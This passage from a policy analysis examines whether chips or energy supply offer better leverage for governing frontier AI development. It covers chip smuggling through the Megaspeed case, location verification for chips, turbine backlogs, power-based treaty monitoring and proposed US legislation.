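Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. They argue that in the worst case governments could halt production, since only a handful of plants make these chips.

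TRENDS Group applies a theory by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who distinguish two advantages of controlling a hub that everyone depends on. The owner can see what passes through the hub, and can also cut off particular users, which makes the hub a chokepoint. Chip makers have both advantages because they know their direct customers and can refuse to supply them. Few energy suppliers have either, since a developer who cannot buy from one can usually turn to another.

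### Smuggling

American export controls depend on chips staying with approved buyers, and many have not. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He also said Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026) and blamed the smuggling on a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

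The senators asked mainly about Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) traces how Megaspeed got the chips. In October 2023, the United States blocked sales of AI chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, Megaspeed passed to a new Singaporean owner, and within four days Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but it then raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Suppliers could ship them without a license because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia reportedly put the company on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

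Huang would not tell the senators how many chips Megaspeed had received. At the $50,000 per chip that TechRadar assumed for Del Complex's imaginary barge, $2 billion would buy 40,000 chips, more than three times the number needed for a frontier training run of 10^26 operations. Nobody has publicly established how many of Megaspeed's chips reached China. Huang wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

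The US government has since tightened the controls. Under rules it issued on November 16, exporters need a license to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The rules also stop Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips they are not allowed to buy. McGuire expects Congress to pass further measures by the end of the year, including a ban on selling China some of ASML's older machines.

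The November rules matter for offshore data centers because Singapore builds them. If Seatrium, the Singaporean shipyard group, fitted out its 30 MW barge in Singapore with American chips, the exporter would need a license for the chips even though the barge has its own generators.

### Can a chip report its location?

Governments would find smuggled chips sooner if the chips themselves revealed that they had moved. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which trusted servers send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on the chip's distance:

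maximum distance (km) = 300 × round-trip time (milliseconds) ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds must be within 600 km of it. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. If smugglers extracted the key, another machine in Singapore could answer in the chip's place, so Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against tampering before this location check can be relied on.

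This check would work less well at sea. A satellite link might raise the round trip to 30 milliseconds, for example, and the limit would then be 4,500 km, which is farther than from Singapore to Shanghai. A barge that trained a model with no data link couldn't reply at all, which would be suspicious but wouldn't help a navy find it.

Inspectors could instead count the chips in each declared data center and install cameras to check that none leave. This needs no new technology, but the country concerned must consent. Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence software helps detect smuggling, but Huang's statement does not explain how it works.

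### Why energy is hard to withhold

Developers can replace one source of power with another. Project Jupiter switched from gas turbines to fuel cells when residents objected, and Crusoe plans to burn gas until its reactors are ready. To deny a company energy, a government would have to block gas, diesel, uranium, solar panels and the grid at the same time.

Electricity is also difficult to deny to a developer because a training run needs so little of the world's supply. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an IEA estimate that data centers used 415 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. Based on these figures, a 20 MW training run would use about one part in 160,000 of the world's electricity supply. Its 12,000 chips would be about one in 1,700 of the world's frontier AI chips,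 a share roughly a hundred times as large.

Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that wind and solar power make it harder for countries to coerce each other over AI. That would help a small country worried about its fuel supply, but anyone trying to enforce an AI agreement would lose the same leverage.

### Gas turbines and transformers

Large gas turbines are the most promising exception outside nuclear fuel, because GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens of Germany and Mitsubishi of Japan make most of them. Martucci (2026) reports GE Vernova's orders in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. Emma Penrod covers the other two for the trade outlet Utility Dive in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (2026) and *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW* (2026).

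| Maker | Backlog, summer 2026 | Wait or planned expansion |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW | Taking reservations for 2031 |
| Siemens Energy | Nearly 70 GW | Three years or more |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW, large turbines only | Plans to double manufacturing capacity |

Together these backlogs come to about 220 GW, nearly twice the on-site gas power that BloombergNEF found planned for data centers worldwide. *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (Penrod, 2026) reports that Siemens Energy thinks high demand could last until 2035. The shortage is also attracting competition. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) describes the Italian company's return while the three leading manufacturers expand their factories.

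Governments have restricted turbine sales for political ends before. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop American companies' foreign subsidiaries and licensees from supplying turbines for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to deliver anyway, and Reagan lifted the ban within months. In 2017 Siemens discovered that four turbines it had sold for a plant in southern Russia had gone to Crimea, in breach of EU sanctions. They later powered two new plants there. A ban on turbines would therefore need agreement among the governments of the countries that make them, and smugglers might still get around it.

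A ban on large turbines would also miss most AI developers, who have avoided the longest waits by ordering smaller turbines, engines and fuel cells. For now, the turbine shortage delays good and bad projects alike, much as the grid queue does. A government could use the shortage to control AI projects by requiring turbine makers to ask their customers about AI, but that would give developers another reason to buy engines.

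Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, are also scarce, and Siemens Energy plans to have 50 percent more capacity to make them by 2030. The shortage mainly affects sites that need high-voltage lines. An off-grid plant next to its data center can generate power at a lower voltage and avoid some of the largest transformers, so withholding them would constrain off-grid sites less than grid-connected ones, which regulators can already see.

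### The argument for power

*Power Is the First AI Policy*, from New York University's Development Research Institute, argues that chips were the scarce input in the first phase of the AI race and that power may decide where computing can go next. It calls the queue for grid connections, transformer supply and local permits "strategic bottlenecks". *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) similarly holds that infrastructure now limits AI progress more than computing does. An Arab News opinion article, *Energy will decide the outcome of the global AI race*, cites an IEA estimate that power problems put about a fifth of planned data center capacity at risk by 2030.

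*The AI Pentad* (2025) goes furthest in treating this scarcity as a means of control. It points out that governments already approve, restrict and modify energy projects, so they could influence AI through the same decisions. It also suggests using energy consumption as a rough measure of how much computing an AI service does.

The claim about scarcity is plausible but fairly recent. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that the energy available in 2024 could have produced about 350 times as many tokens as AI services actually did, and concludes that the shortage then was of installed hardware. But scarcity alone does not give anyone control over a particular developer. A shortage of grid power in Virginia slows the whole industry there, while a company rich enough to buy its own turbines can leave. Governments can use their approval powers against that company only if its new power source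 also needs approval, and only on grounds the law allows.

Power has more support as a means of verification. Five of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include monitoring power consumption. Analysts would search utility records for customers whose demand is high and steady day and night. This requires the utility's cooperation, and an off-grid site has no utility records to search. Even on the grid, the method gets harder as sites get smaller. There are roughly 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, by an estimate Koopmanschap and Barten cite, but perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these.

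Power readings are more useful after inspectors have found a site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that they could help inspectors tell whether a model is being developed or used by customers, because the two kinds of work draw power in different patterns. Scher and Thiergart doubt this would work against a cheating government, because it could run extra computations to disguise the pattern. If other checks left doubts, inspectors could have the whole building's power cut off, which would work just as well off-grid as long as they were already inside.

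*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) profiles a small group of engineers working on data center verification, which would let governments that agreed to slow AI down check on each other.

### The argument for chips

In a section titled "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers", Scher and Thiergart first argue that a government could hide many small sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Governments can also power such clusters from existing sources. The US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

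They also argue that chips are closer to what an AI agreement would regulate. In late 2024, when they wrote, more than 80 percent of data center electricity went to work other than AI. Inspecting every large data center would therefore waste effort, and it might expose secret government networks. Fewer than 20 factories matter for AI chips, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory where it was made.

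The Megaspeed case is a problem for this position because it suggests that large numbers of chips can pass through a company that officials would have had good reason to question. Supporters can reply that the export rules did not require anyone to get a license to sell to Megaspeed or to report where its chips went. Tracking every chip from the factory would be much stricter than those rules, but it would not recover chips already sold, and it would need the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands as well as the United States.

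Scher and Thiergart recommend watching data center construction as well as chips. They think that watching data centers alone may be enough for domestic rules, which cover companies in a government's own territory. Permits and satellite images may therefore be enough for an off-grid campus in Texas, but chip records are the better starting point for finding a foreign government's secret project.

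### Smaller runs and scattered sites

Developers need less computing every year to reach a given level of AI capability, which weakens control through both energy and chips. Scher and Thiergart used an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates a factor of about six. Combined with the 1.6-fold yearly gain in chip efficiency, these rates would reduce the power needed for a 20 MW training run to between 2 and 4 MW after one year, and to less than 1 MW after two. A 1 MW data center can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket.

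A smaller number of chips is also easier to steal or smuggle. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to stay effective for longer than searches for hidden sites, because inspectors track each chip, however few a training run needs. The most capable models may still need large clusters, since developers can use each gain in efficiency to train a better model. Regulators who target only the newest models could then focus on the largest sites, but older capabilities could spread to developers whom nobody is monitoring.

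Splitting a training run among several sites hides its power use better than it hides its chips. Google trained its first Gemini models across more than one data center, and researchers are reducing how often the sites have to exchange data. Scher and Thiergart imagine a run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centers. Each site would draw about 6 MW, below every grid threshold in Texas or Washington and below the size that satellite searches reliably find. The developer would still have to acquire all 100,000 chips. Barges with fiber cables could take part in such a run.

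### Rules that do not depend on either

Members of Congress have also proposed regulating AI developers directly. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

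The duties in these bills apply to developers and models, so an American company would have the same obligations whether it trained a model on grid power or beside its own gas plant. Schiff's bill would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could ask what a training run is for, which they can't learn from power meters or sales records. If a developer hid its project, there would be no evaluators on site, and officials would have to find it through its chips, its power plant or someone who worked there.
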